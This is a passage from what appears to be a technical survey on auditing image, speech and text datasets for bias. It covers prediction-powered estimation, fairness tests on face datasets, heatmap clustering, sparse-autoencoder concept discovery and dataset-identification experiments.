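Each label is 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For the classifier above, the model's labels average 4.74% over the whole dataset. In the checked sample, the human labels average 2.74 percentage points less than the model's, so the estimate is 2%. This method comes from survey research, where it is called the difference estimator. It works for any pattern of model errors, as long as the checked items are a random sample of the dataset and people label them correctly. An audit that compares groups still needs a checked sample from each group.

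The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

√(*σ*²ₑ/*n* + *σ*²ₘ/*N*).

Here *σ*²ₑ is the variance of the differences between human and model labels, *σ*²ₘ is the variance of the model's labels, *n* is the number of checked items, and *N* is the number of items in the dataset. When *N* is in the millions, the second term hardly matters. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

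With 2,000 checked items, the classifier in the example gives a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. Counting only the human labels gives 0.31, so using the classifier makes the estimate less precise. About 40 of the 2,000 items have the property, but the classifier misses four of them and wrongly labels 59 others. To use the classifier, the auditor has to estimate how often it makes these errors, which are more common than the property itself.

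If the specificity were 0.999, the classifier would make about six errors in the sample, and the standard error would fall to 0.12 points. Getting the same standard error by hand alone would require checking about 13,000 items.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, offer a tuned version that avoids the loss. It starts from the share in the hand-checked sample and uses the model only to adjust it:

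estimate = average human label in the sample + *λ* · (average model label over all items − average model label in the sample).

Setting *λ* to 0 leaves out the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The program estimates the best value from the data. For the classifier with a specificity of 0.97, that value is about 0.38, which gives a standard error of 0.26 points, lower than with either the original method or the human labels alone.

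Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that, in large samples, the original prediction-powered method is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for a very large dataset with 2,000 checked items and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90:

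| True share | Specificity | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The same classifier is very helpful when the property is common, although it was little use for a rare one. If 30% of items have the property, checking 2,000 items with the classifier's help is about as informative as checking 8,000 without a model.

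The original method requires a model that was not trained on the hand-labelled items, because a model usually makes fewer errors on its own training examples. An auditor who also has to train the model could split these items between training and checking, but would then have fewer for each. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a version that uses all the items for both purposes and found it more precise than splitting them.

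### Statistical tests for face datasets

Sometimes an auditor wants to test whether a dataset is balanced rather than estimate a share. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) designed statistical tests for this that allow for classifier errors. They used 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Three people labelled every image by gender and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. This let the researchers compare the automatic audit with a complete manual one.

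An existing classifier recognised gender with 97% accuracy on CelebA and 94% on the generated faces. Skin type was much harder to recognise, and the researchers' own classifier for it reached 76% on the generated faces, after training on at least an eighth of them, and never exceeded 65% on CelebA.

To test whether the share of women is 50%, the method replaces some of the classifier's labels with simulated coin tosses. If the classifier is 94% accurate, the method replaces 6% of the labels. It then calculates the probability of a result at least this far from 50% arising by chance. The method repeats these steps many times and takes the median probability. A similar test compares men with women by randomly swapping some of the gender labels and replacing some of the skin-type labels with human labels.

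These changes usually make it harder to find a bias. When Lafargue and colleagues compared the datasets with reference shares, such as world figures for age and skin type, 20 of 135 results showed no clear difference after they allowed for classifier errors, compared with six when they ignored them. When they compared men and women, allowing for errors changed 88 of 126 results and made the verdict more lenient in 84 of those. They accept this second comparison's tendency to miss biases because they think too many false alarms would discourage people from using it.

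Still, 11 of 70 comparisons between men and women in the generated faces showed a difference that the complete human labels did not support. Prediction-powered inference seems a better choice for most audits because it corrects the estimate itself and also shows how large any difference is.

The audit found that 73% of the women in CelebA but only 36% of the men appeared to be in their twenties. The company that made the generated faces had aimed for nearly equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Even so, among these faces, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest.

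### Gender, age and accent from a voice

Models can also label speakers, but their accuracy varies greatly between attributes. In the Common Voice study by Olijslager and colleagues, simple classifiers used a model's representation of each voice to predict the speaker's declared gender with 90 to 91% accuracy, age with 38 to 45% and accent with 26 to 30%.

The age test had only three groups and the accent test only five. Since 51% of the speakers in the study had a US accent, labelling every speaker as US would have been more accurate than using the accent classifier. The researchers adjusted the training for the uneven group sizes, which can lower overall accuracy. On a second collection, with eight accent groups from the United States, accuracy was about 12%, no better than random guessing.

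Other systems do better. Olijslager and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 99.8% for gender with a stronger speech model, and an average error of about five years for age. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) tested six general-purpose models that accept audio, using recordings from Common Voice. Five of them recognised gender with 96.1 to 99.9% accuracy, but age with only 57 to 66%. The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, scored zero on both, probably because it declined to answer. Tam and Chen had selected speakers whose age and gender were obvious to listeners, so accuracy may be lower on ordinary recordings. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate.

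These are all overall figures, but an auditor needs the accuracy for each group. Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy can differ between groups. In Olijslager and colleagues' second collection, a system that judged whether two clips came from the same person had an error rate of 39% for women and 33% for men. That is a different task, but a representation that works less well for women's voices might also reveal their age or accent less reliably.

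Gender classifiers are probably accurate enough to fill some of the gaps in Common Voice's metadata. Suppose women recorded 29% of the English clips without a declared gender, and a classifier is 97.5% accurate for both men and women. It would label 30.1% of those clips as recorded by women, a small error compared with the uncertainty left by the missing answers. The auditor should still check a sample by ear, especially in languages other than English.

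Accents are harder because most are rare. Scottish English accounts for 2.6% of the English clips. A classifier with a specificity of 0.97 would wrongly label another 2.9% of the clips as Scottish, which is more than the share that actually are.

### Appearance and identity

The metadata is not a perfect reference for testing these classifiers. Tam and Chen compared the declared age and gender of 200 random Common Voice speakers with what listeners heard. The two differed for 23% of speakers, 18% on age and 5% on gender. With 200 speakers, the margin of error for the total is about 6 percentage points.

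Some of these speakers may have chosen the wrong option, shared an account or had an unusual voice. A classifier that labelled gender exactly as listeners do would match only about 95% of the genders that speakers declared. Near-perfect results on Common Voice are therefore more likely when researchers first remove ambiguous speakers, as Tam and Chen did.

Photographs usually come with no declaration to compare a label with, so a more basic objection is that a label such as "woman" or "Latino" in LAION-400M records a model's classification of the person's appearance, which may differ from who the person is. Girrbach and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that such labels can misgender people, that two gender categories leave out non-binary people, and that racial categories have no clear boundaries. They also warn that labels on this scale could make passing social assumptions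 look like objective facts, which later researchers might build on.

They reply that models learn stereotypes from appearance, so finding the source of a stereotype requires data about appearance. They use the labels only for statistics about groups, and they release the gender and race labels only to people who request them and accept terms that rule out uses such as surveillance and commercial profiling. They also recommend that creators of future datasets ask people to describe themselves where possible.

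The reply is convincing for the question they studied, because CLIP has no access to how the people in its training images identify and can only learn from what the images and captions contain. It is weaker if the auditor wants to know who took part in a dataset or whom it leaves out. In the English part of Common Voice, for example, 70 speakers gave an answer other than male or female, and a classifier with only two categories would count them all as men or women.

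## Searching for biases nobody has listed

Counting and classifying both start from a list of questions. The researchers who annotated LAION-400M had to choose gender and race before they could label anyone, and REVISE tests many combinations, but mostly of things someone has already annotated. Text is a partial exception, because a program can test every word in a set of reviews without anyone listing the words first. Photographs and recordings don't come divided into such units, so an auditor who never thinks of copyright notices won't discover that they appear mainly on pictures of horses.

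Researchers have looked for unlisted biases by examining which parts of an image influence a trained model, grouping the items a model gets wrong, and breaking images down into recurring visual features.

### Heatmaps and SpRAy

One common way to calculate an attribution map, or heatmap of what influenced a model, is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's score for a class such as "horse" and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides every neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it:

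*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

Here *R*ⱼ is neuron *j*'s share, and *z*ᵢⱼ is neuron *i*'s contribution to neuron *j*. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses heatmaps of the image areas that influenced each answer to compare two accurate models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) For some horse pictures, a neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while an older type of classifier's heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag like this. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier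 changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The tags were in the data, but an auditor who looked only at the neural network's attribution maps would have missed them, because these maps can reveal a bias in the data only if the network has learned it.

Heatmaps also take at least as long to read as the pictures themselves. SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, reduces this work by clustering them. It calculates a heatmap for every picture in a class and measures how similar each pair is, for example with

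*s* = exp(−‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖² / 2*σ*²),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two maps as lists of values, and *σ* sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps diverge. SpRAy then treats the maps as a network with these similarities as links. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links give each map a position in a space with only a few dimensions, where similar maps lie close together and an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many clusters to look for, a choice that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, calls critical.

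SpRAy produced four clusters for the older classifier's horse pictures: horses with riders, source tags in portrait pictures, source tags in landscape pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed that the neural network used the borders of airplane pictures to classify them. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the edges, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

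If each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k also had four clusters, a person spending five minutes on each cluster would need about 330 hours to read them all, which is less than a fifth of a person-year.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski object that SpRAy uses only the heatmaps. This is easy to address when a person reads the clusters, because the auditor can display the photographs beside the maps. The objection is stronger against the clustering itself, which compares where the highlighted areas are but not what they contain. That is probably why the source tags ended up in two clusters. For the same reason, a tag and a shadow in the same corner could end up in one cluster.

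Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that SpRAy can also cluster maps from a network's deeper layers, which tend to represent content separately from position. Their tests still gave mixed results. They used nine versions of five image collections, eight of which had 1,000 pictures each and a strong spurious association that they had created or exaggerated. They checked whether SpRAy could separate the pictures with the relevant feature from those without it.

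SpRAy's clusters were almost perfect when the feature was the brightness of the background, but much worse when it was the boldness of a watermark on portraits. In one version, ten of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, and SpRAy found six of them but wrongly included 24 others. The researchers got no usable clusters when hair colour was associated with gender. They got labels good enough for further experiments in five of the nine versions, sometimes only after extensive tuning. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

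Some of these failures would still have been useful to an auditor. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all in the same class. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped people by background colour. Nobody had planted either association, and the search is meant to find unexpected ones, although such associations easily arise by chance in samples of 1,000.

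Heatmaps are also poorly suited to features without a location. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on artifacts added to the images. Heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know about the artifact in advance, especially if the artifact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes made a model appear to rely on an artifact when it did not.

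*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown artifacts. Its test compares models that rely on an artifact with models that don't, but an auditor rarely has a model known to be free of the bias.

### Grouping a model's errors

DOMINO and FACTS start from a model's mistakes. For each test picture, DOMINO takes the model's prediction, the correct label and CLIP's representation of the picture. It fits a Gaussian mixture to these data to group pictures that look alike and have similar labels and predictions. It then names each cluster with the words that CLIP places closest to it. FACTS first trains the model to rely more on biased features, which makes the errors easier to separate. It then clusters the pictures in each class separately and names the clusters with the most frequent words in automatic captions.

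*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) points out that these methods can miss a bias that the test set shares. It reports that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, so if the proportions are the same there, seven or eight show a turtle underwater. Even if a model got 40% of these wrong, it would make only three errors, which is too few to form a convincing cluster. If every test picture showed a beach, there would be no such errors to find.

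When the test set contains the difficult cases, error groups can reveal weak spots that metadata misses. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applied this approach to chest X-rays and skin lesions. It found groups in which the model was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting the data by metadata showed no such weak spots. The groups matched visual features of the images but not the patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so an auditor concerned about demographic groups still needs to compare them directly.

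Someone also has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this correctly. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 pictures in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from DOMINO, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza".

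An earlier study asked data scientists for similar descriptions but did not check them. Johnson and colleagues searched for new pictures that matched each description and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object. They found enough pictures to test 136 descriptions.

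| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between DOMINO and the random errors was statistically significant. Still, more than a quarter of the descriptions based on DOMINO's groups were wrong, and an auditor who acted on those would collect the wrong data.

Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the descriptions were right, compared with 61% overall for the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs select pictures the model got wrong. A group might contain 15 snowy pictures in which the model missed a train, even though it finds trains in most other snowy pictures. For three-quarters of the programs' groups, the three students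 who saw the same pictures did not all give the same description. The remedy is to treat each description as a guess and test it on new pictures, including ones the model got right.

### Finding features with ConceptScope

ConceptScope examines the training images directly, so it doesn't depend on errors in a test set. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal representation as a few active features from a large set. CLIP divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch, along with the picture as a whole, as a list of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder converts such a list, *z*, into 32,768 feature values, *f*(*z*), most of them zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original list as *ẑ*. Training minimises

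‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ*‖*f*(*z*)‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity of the features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. (The paper has *z* instead of *f*(*z*) in the second term, presumably by mistake, since training can't change *z*.) Many of the resulting features correspond to things a person can recognise, such as sand, graffiti or knitted fabric, although nobody supplied a list of them.

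Choi and Lim discarded features that never responded strongly or that responded to too many pictures, which left 3,103, about a tenth of the original number. They used the language model GPT-4o to suggest a name for each remaining feature from the five pictures with the strongest response, for about $7 in total. Judging by the speed they report, training the autoencoder on ImageNet-1k took about 22 hours on one graphics card, plus the time to run CLIP.

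A feature that often appears in a class may simply be part of the object. To separate shells from beaches, ConceptScope takes the 20 strongest features in each class and tests them on 128 random pictures. It hides the areas where a feature is active, then hides everything else, and measures how well the remaining picture matches the name of the class according to CLIP. If *P* is this match, then

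necessity = average of *P*(whole picture) / *P*(picture without the feature),

sufficiency = average of *P*(only the feature) / *P*(whole picture).

A feature's alignment score is the mean of its necessity and sufficiency scores. In the class "freight car", for example, hiding the areas matching the feature "freight train" lowered the match from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only those areas raised it to 0.27. This gives a necessity of 1.25, a sufficiency of 1.08 and an alignment score of about 1.17. Hiding the railroad tracks hardly changed the match, and showing only the tracks lowered it.

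Features with high scores for their class are *target* concepts, and the rest are *context* concepts. A context concept is a *bias* concept if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts in that class. For freight cars, "freight train" is a target concept, while tracks and graffiti are common context concepts.

The scores depend on CLIP, which may have learned the same associations from the web. Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto pictures of oceans and forests. CLIP matched the name "albatross" slightly better with the ocean pictures (0.281 against 0.252), but the alignment score for "ocean" was only 0.83 to 0.88, well below the score for "seabird" (1.05 to 1.15). Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also agreed closely on which concepts were targets, with an average kappa of 0.875. This agreement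 is reassuring, but all three versions were trained on web images and captions and could share some biases.

### How well ConceptScope performs

Choi and Lim first checked whether the features respond to what they seem to represent, using six datasets with human labels. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct (precision) with the share of true cases found (recall). ConceptScope averaged 0.72. For comparison, a language model that judged whether automatic captions of the pictures implied the property scored 0.58 with captions from LLaVA-NeXT and 0.43 with captions from BLIP-2. Captions often omitted details, for instance describing a bubbly texture as "irregular shapes".

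The comparison gives ConceptScope an advantage, because the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature and cutoff for each property but gave the caption method no such help. An auditor searching for an unknown bias would not have labelled examples of it. The captioning models are also old, and asking a newer one directly about each property would probably work better, though the auditor would have to know which property to ask about.

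A second test used datasets with known spurious associations. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water. In CelebA, about 93% of the blond people are women. NICO++ has six classes, such as mammals and plants, and each appears with one kind of background in 75, 90 or 95% of its training pictures. For each feature that a method linked to a bias, the researchers checked what share of the ten strongest test pictures showed it.

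| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias (FACTS with heatmaps) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 73% | 74% |

The NICO++ test set has equal numbers of six backgrounds in each class, so picking pictures at random would score about 17%. DOMINO scored only slightly higher. ConceptScope did better than the error-based methods even though the balanced test set favored them by including many pictures that broke the association between class and background. The error-based methods would probably do worse on a test set with the same bias as the training data.

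In real datasets, ConceptScope linked mannequins with necklaces, ice rinks with New York City, and bridegrooms with East Asian culture. Choi and Lim also divided ImageNet's validation pictures by how strongly the target and bias concepts appeared. Across 34 models, accuracy tended to be highest when both concepts were strong. It fell when only the bias concept was weak, which is consistent with the models relying on that concept, though the pictures may also have differed in other ways.

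### A relative threshold

ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, but this number is a poor measure of how biased the classes are. ConceptScope compares each concept's strength with the strengths of the others in its class, so it can flag a very mild skew. Suppose nine context concepts have a strength of 0.04 and a tenth, "beach", has a strength of 0.05. Beach is then three standard deviations above the mean and counts as a bias. If its strength were 0.40, it would still be three standard deviations above the mean.

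A class can avoid a flag if its strongest concepts are nearly equal in strength, but most classes will have at least one concept above the threshold. If the strengths were normally distributed, about 16% would be more than one standard deviation above the mean. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 features tested per class are typically context concepts, but if 12 to 17 are, the rule would flag about 1.9 to 2.7 per class, a range that includes the reported average.

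Choi and Lim justify the threshold with the silhouette score, which measures how clearly two groups separate. They tried thresholds of zero to three standard deviations, and one standard deviation gave the best average score, 0.67. However, multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change the score, so it can't distinguish a mild skew from a severe one either.

The rule also doesn't compare a class with the rest of the dataset. If grass were the strongest background in every animal class, the rule would flag it in all of them, even though it wouldn't help a model tell the classes apart. The rule would probably miss a black bar that appeared on 2% of the pictures in one class and nowhere else, because other backgrounds in that class are stronger.

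An auditor can fix both problems by using ConceptScope only to supply the features. After choosing a cutoff for each feature, such as the activation of 0.5 that Choi and Lim use to report shares, the auditor can count how many pictures exceed it inside and outside the class. The auditor can then use the odds ratio and a minimum difference in frequency to identify associations large enough to matter, and should check the strongest ones by hand. Checking 100 random turtle pictures would take eight minutes at the crowd workers' pace and give the share that show a beach to within about 8.5 percentage points.

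Leatherback turtles spend nearly all their lives at sea, so pictures of them on beaches misrepresent where they live, though they may well reflect where people photograph them. Whether the beaches are a problem depends on which of the two the pictures are compared with.

### Whether the features are reliable

A feature with a clear name may not consistently represent one thing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe several common faults. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, merge concepts that often occur together, or learn a general feature that fails to respond where a more specific one does. In an audit, an autoencoder could split "beach" into sand, surf and palm trees, each too weak to attract attention. If a "beach" feature didn't respond to beaches with sunbathers because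 another feature covered them, a count based on it would be too low.

Klotz and colleagues compared autoencoder features with human annotations and found that representing a concept with several features together worked better than choosing a single one. They also created pairs of images that differ in only one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the right features switched on or off. Their two measures could reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, which existing measures of interpretability could not. Autoencoders with more features matched the annotations better but tended to respond less accurately to the changes, so the researchers recommend a moderate number.

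Training the same autoencoder again can produce different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment on the language model Llama 3 8B in which two runs shared only 30% of their features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features reappear when the random starting point changes. Rare features tend to be less stable than frequent, clear ones. This is a problem for an audit because people are also most likely to overlook rare features.

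Vision models have the same problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, a later paper by ConceptScope's creators, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 12,288 features on a smaller version of CLIP. In a standard autoencoder of the type ConceptScope uses, only about 4,000 features reappeared consistently across three runs. Their new method, which optimises the features for each picture separately instead of predicting them in one step, raised this to about 9,000. It takes more computing time, and they have tested it only on relatively small models.

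ConceptScope's test scores hardly changed across four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less. This is consistent with the later results because the tests covered well-known things such as water and blond hair, which different runs can represent equally well with different features. ConceptScope also keeps only features that respond strongly to something, and these are probably more stable than the rest. But an auditor who finds an unexpected feature in a single run can't be sure that another run would find it.

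*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) warns that automatic naming can produce plausible descriptions even for random features, so a sensible name is weak evidence that a feature is reproducible. It also found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same part of the model's representation in each run. The underlying information may therefore be stable even when its division into features is not. An auditor's simplest precaution is to train three autoencoders and prioritize associations that appear in all three. At the speed Choi and Lim reported, this would take about 66 hours of computing. Associations that appear in only one autoencoder may still be real, so the auditor should check some of them by hand.

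### Unlisted groups in speech

Far fewer studies have searched for unlisted biases in speech. Those discussed here group speakers by how well a recogniser works for them, as error-based methods do for images. None of them lists recurring sounds, such as hiss or traffic, and links them to labels, as ConceptScope does with visual concepts.

The clearest example comes from Amazon's voice assistant. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used a model to represent each speaker's voice as a list of numbers and sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. They ranked the clusters by the speech recogniser's average confidence and took the lowest five. These contained 10% of the speakers, and the recogniser's word error rate was 65% higher for them than for everyone else.

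The researchers also grouped speakers by US postal code. They chose areas where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, and selected the category with the largest drop in confidence. The error rate in those areas was 41.7% higher than elsewhere, but they contributed only 0.8% of the data. The two results come from different datasets, so the gaps in error rate aren't strictly comparable. The difference in coverage is more informative, because grouping by postal code can find only groups that live close together and appear in the census.

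The voice clusters have no names, and their speakers may share no trait that a listener could describe. People also seem to find the worst clusters harder to understand, since all three human transcribers disagreed on 16.7% of those recordings, compared with 11.8% of the others. If a dataset relies on such transcripts, its label errors will be concentrated among the same speakers. *Houston we have a Divergence* (2024) also compares how well speech recognition models work for different subgroups.

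An auditor could apply Dheram and colleagues' method to Common Voice without using its incomplete metadata. Listening to one clip from each of 20 speakers in each of the five worst clusters would take about eight minutes. The auditor might recognise an accent or a poor microphone, but would need to compare these clips with clips from the other clusters to confirm the cause.

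## Testing whether a model can use a hidden signal

Another way to find unexpected biases is to remove everything that should reveal the label and train a model on what remains. If the model can still predict the label, the data contain a signal that people may never have noticed. For example, a model shouldn't be able to recognise dogs from photographs with the dogs cut out.

If *f* is the part of an item that the model sees and *y* is the label, the best accuracy any model can reach is the average over all items of

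max *P*(*y* | *f*),

which is the probability of the most likely label given *f*. When *f* carries no information about the label, this is the same for every item, and the model can do no better than always choose the most common label. The share of items with that label is the chance level. A model that clearly beats it on new items must have found a signal, even if nobody can say what the signal is. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have been too simple or had too few examples.

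### Name That Dataset

A model can also be trained to predict which dataset an item came from. If several image datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, no model could tell which one a picture came from. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested this by training a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet. The classifier identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance.

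Part of this result was unsurprising because some datasets specialised in street scenes and others in single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from pictures in five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars. Such differences probably affect models too, since classifiers trained to find pictures containing cars had an average precision of 53.4% on their own dataset but only 27.5% on the others.

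The test shows that datasets differ but not which of them is wrong. As Torralba and Efros pointed out, comparing a dataset with the real visual world would require another dataset to represent that world, and that dataset could also be biased.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with much larger collections: YFCC, which comes from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned web images; and DataComp, with about a billion. Liu and He trained a neural network on a million images from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of 30,000 new images, while random guessing would average 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

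As a control, Liu and He divided images from YFCC at random into three groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. It could memorise small training sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%. Memorisation therefore can't explain the result for the real datasets. They also blurred images from the real datasets, added noise or reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy never fell below 68%, so they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces such as compression artefacts.

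Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to isolate the signal by transforming the images in various ways and training a new model on each version. Chance accuracy was again 33.3%.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Small patches in random order | about 80% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each point | 73.1% |
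| One-paragraph captions written by a model | 66.1% |
| One-sentence captions written by a model | 63.8% |
| List of the objects present | about 52% |
| Individual pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 48.5% |

Outlines also reveal which objects are present, so these figures overlap and don't measure how much each kind of information contributes. But they can still help researchers decide what to look for. YFCC images are darker on average, which explains much of the result for colour. According to Zeng and colleagues, YFCC also has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds. They suggest this may be because DataComp's creators selected images that resembled those in ImageNet.

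### Image size as a signal

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the networks mainly recognised traces of the images' original sizes. Typical sizes differ between the three collections, and software has to resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels for the network. Shrinking a large picture and enlarging a small one leave different traces, which can survive blurring and noise.

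To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49–57% to CC. In another experiment, they shrank every real image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, which lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

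They also shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on these differences were 88 to 89% accurate, better than those trained on the pictures themselves. However, shrinking a picture removes fine detail, so the differences contain edges and textures as well as traces of resizing.

The networks can clearly use image size, but they probably don't need it. Liu and He reduced their images to 64 by 64 pixels and still got 78.4%, using 100 times as many training images as Saleknia and Sabokrou. With enough examples, a network may learn other differences when the size traces are weak.

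To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou propose clustering the images without using the dataset names. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert each image into a list of features with DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture.
2. Reduce each list to 20 numbers.
3. Sort the images into as many clusters as there are datasets.
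4. Match clusters to datasets in the way that gives the highest accuracy.

Accuracy was only 47.0% for the three collections. The same method recovered the categories of four ordinary labelled datasets with 70 to 84% accuracy, so it can find large differences in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ in content much less than the earlier results suggested.

But 47% is better read as a lower limit. Clustering finds the main divisions among the images, which may be between people, landscapes and products, even if every collection contains all three. One of their experiments shows how much it can miss. They used software to increase the resolution of DataComp images and compared the new versions with the originals. A simple classifier using DINOv2 features told them apart with 76.6% accuracy, while clustering scored 50.0%, the chance level. The features contained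 enough information to detect the change in resolution, but clustering ignored it, as intended.

The captions are probably a better guide to content because they contain no pixels. A captioning model might describe small or blurry pictures differently, but this seems unlikely to explain an accuracy of 64 to 66%. The content of the three collections therefore differs substantially, but not enough to explain the full 84.7%.

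Traces of resizing do little harm if people use each collection separately, but they matter more when someone combines sources with different labels. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how some datasets for detecting COVID-19 took X-rays of infected and uninfected people from different sources. A model could then recognise the source instead of the disease.

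### Hiding the object or the opinion

Testing whether a model can identify which dataset an item came from requires several datasets, but an auditor can test a single one by hiding the part of each item that should determine its label. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They cut out the rectangle containing each object and filled the gap with black or with copies of the background. Models trained on these pictures correctly classified about 40 to 50% of new ones, compared with 11% by chance.

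Much smaller pieces of background can be enough. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison of object-recognition datasets in which models were given only a small, apparently blank area of each image and still beat chance on every dataset. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), models beat chance on six of eight agricultural datasets using patches that were mostly background. A person can easily recognise a beach behind a turtle, but the signal in a blank patch more likely comes from the camera, the lighting or how the file was processed.

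The relevant part of a product review is harder to hide, because the opinion can appear anywhere. A more useful test gives the model only text that shouldn't express an opinion, such as the product's name or the review with all the evaluative words deleted. Predicting the rating from the first five words would prove little, since many reviews begin with "I love this".

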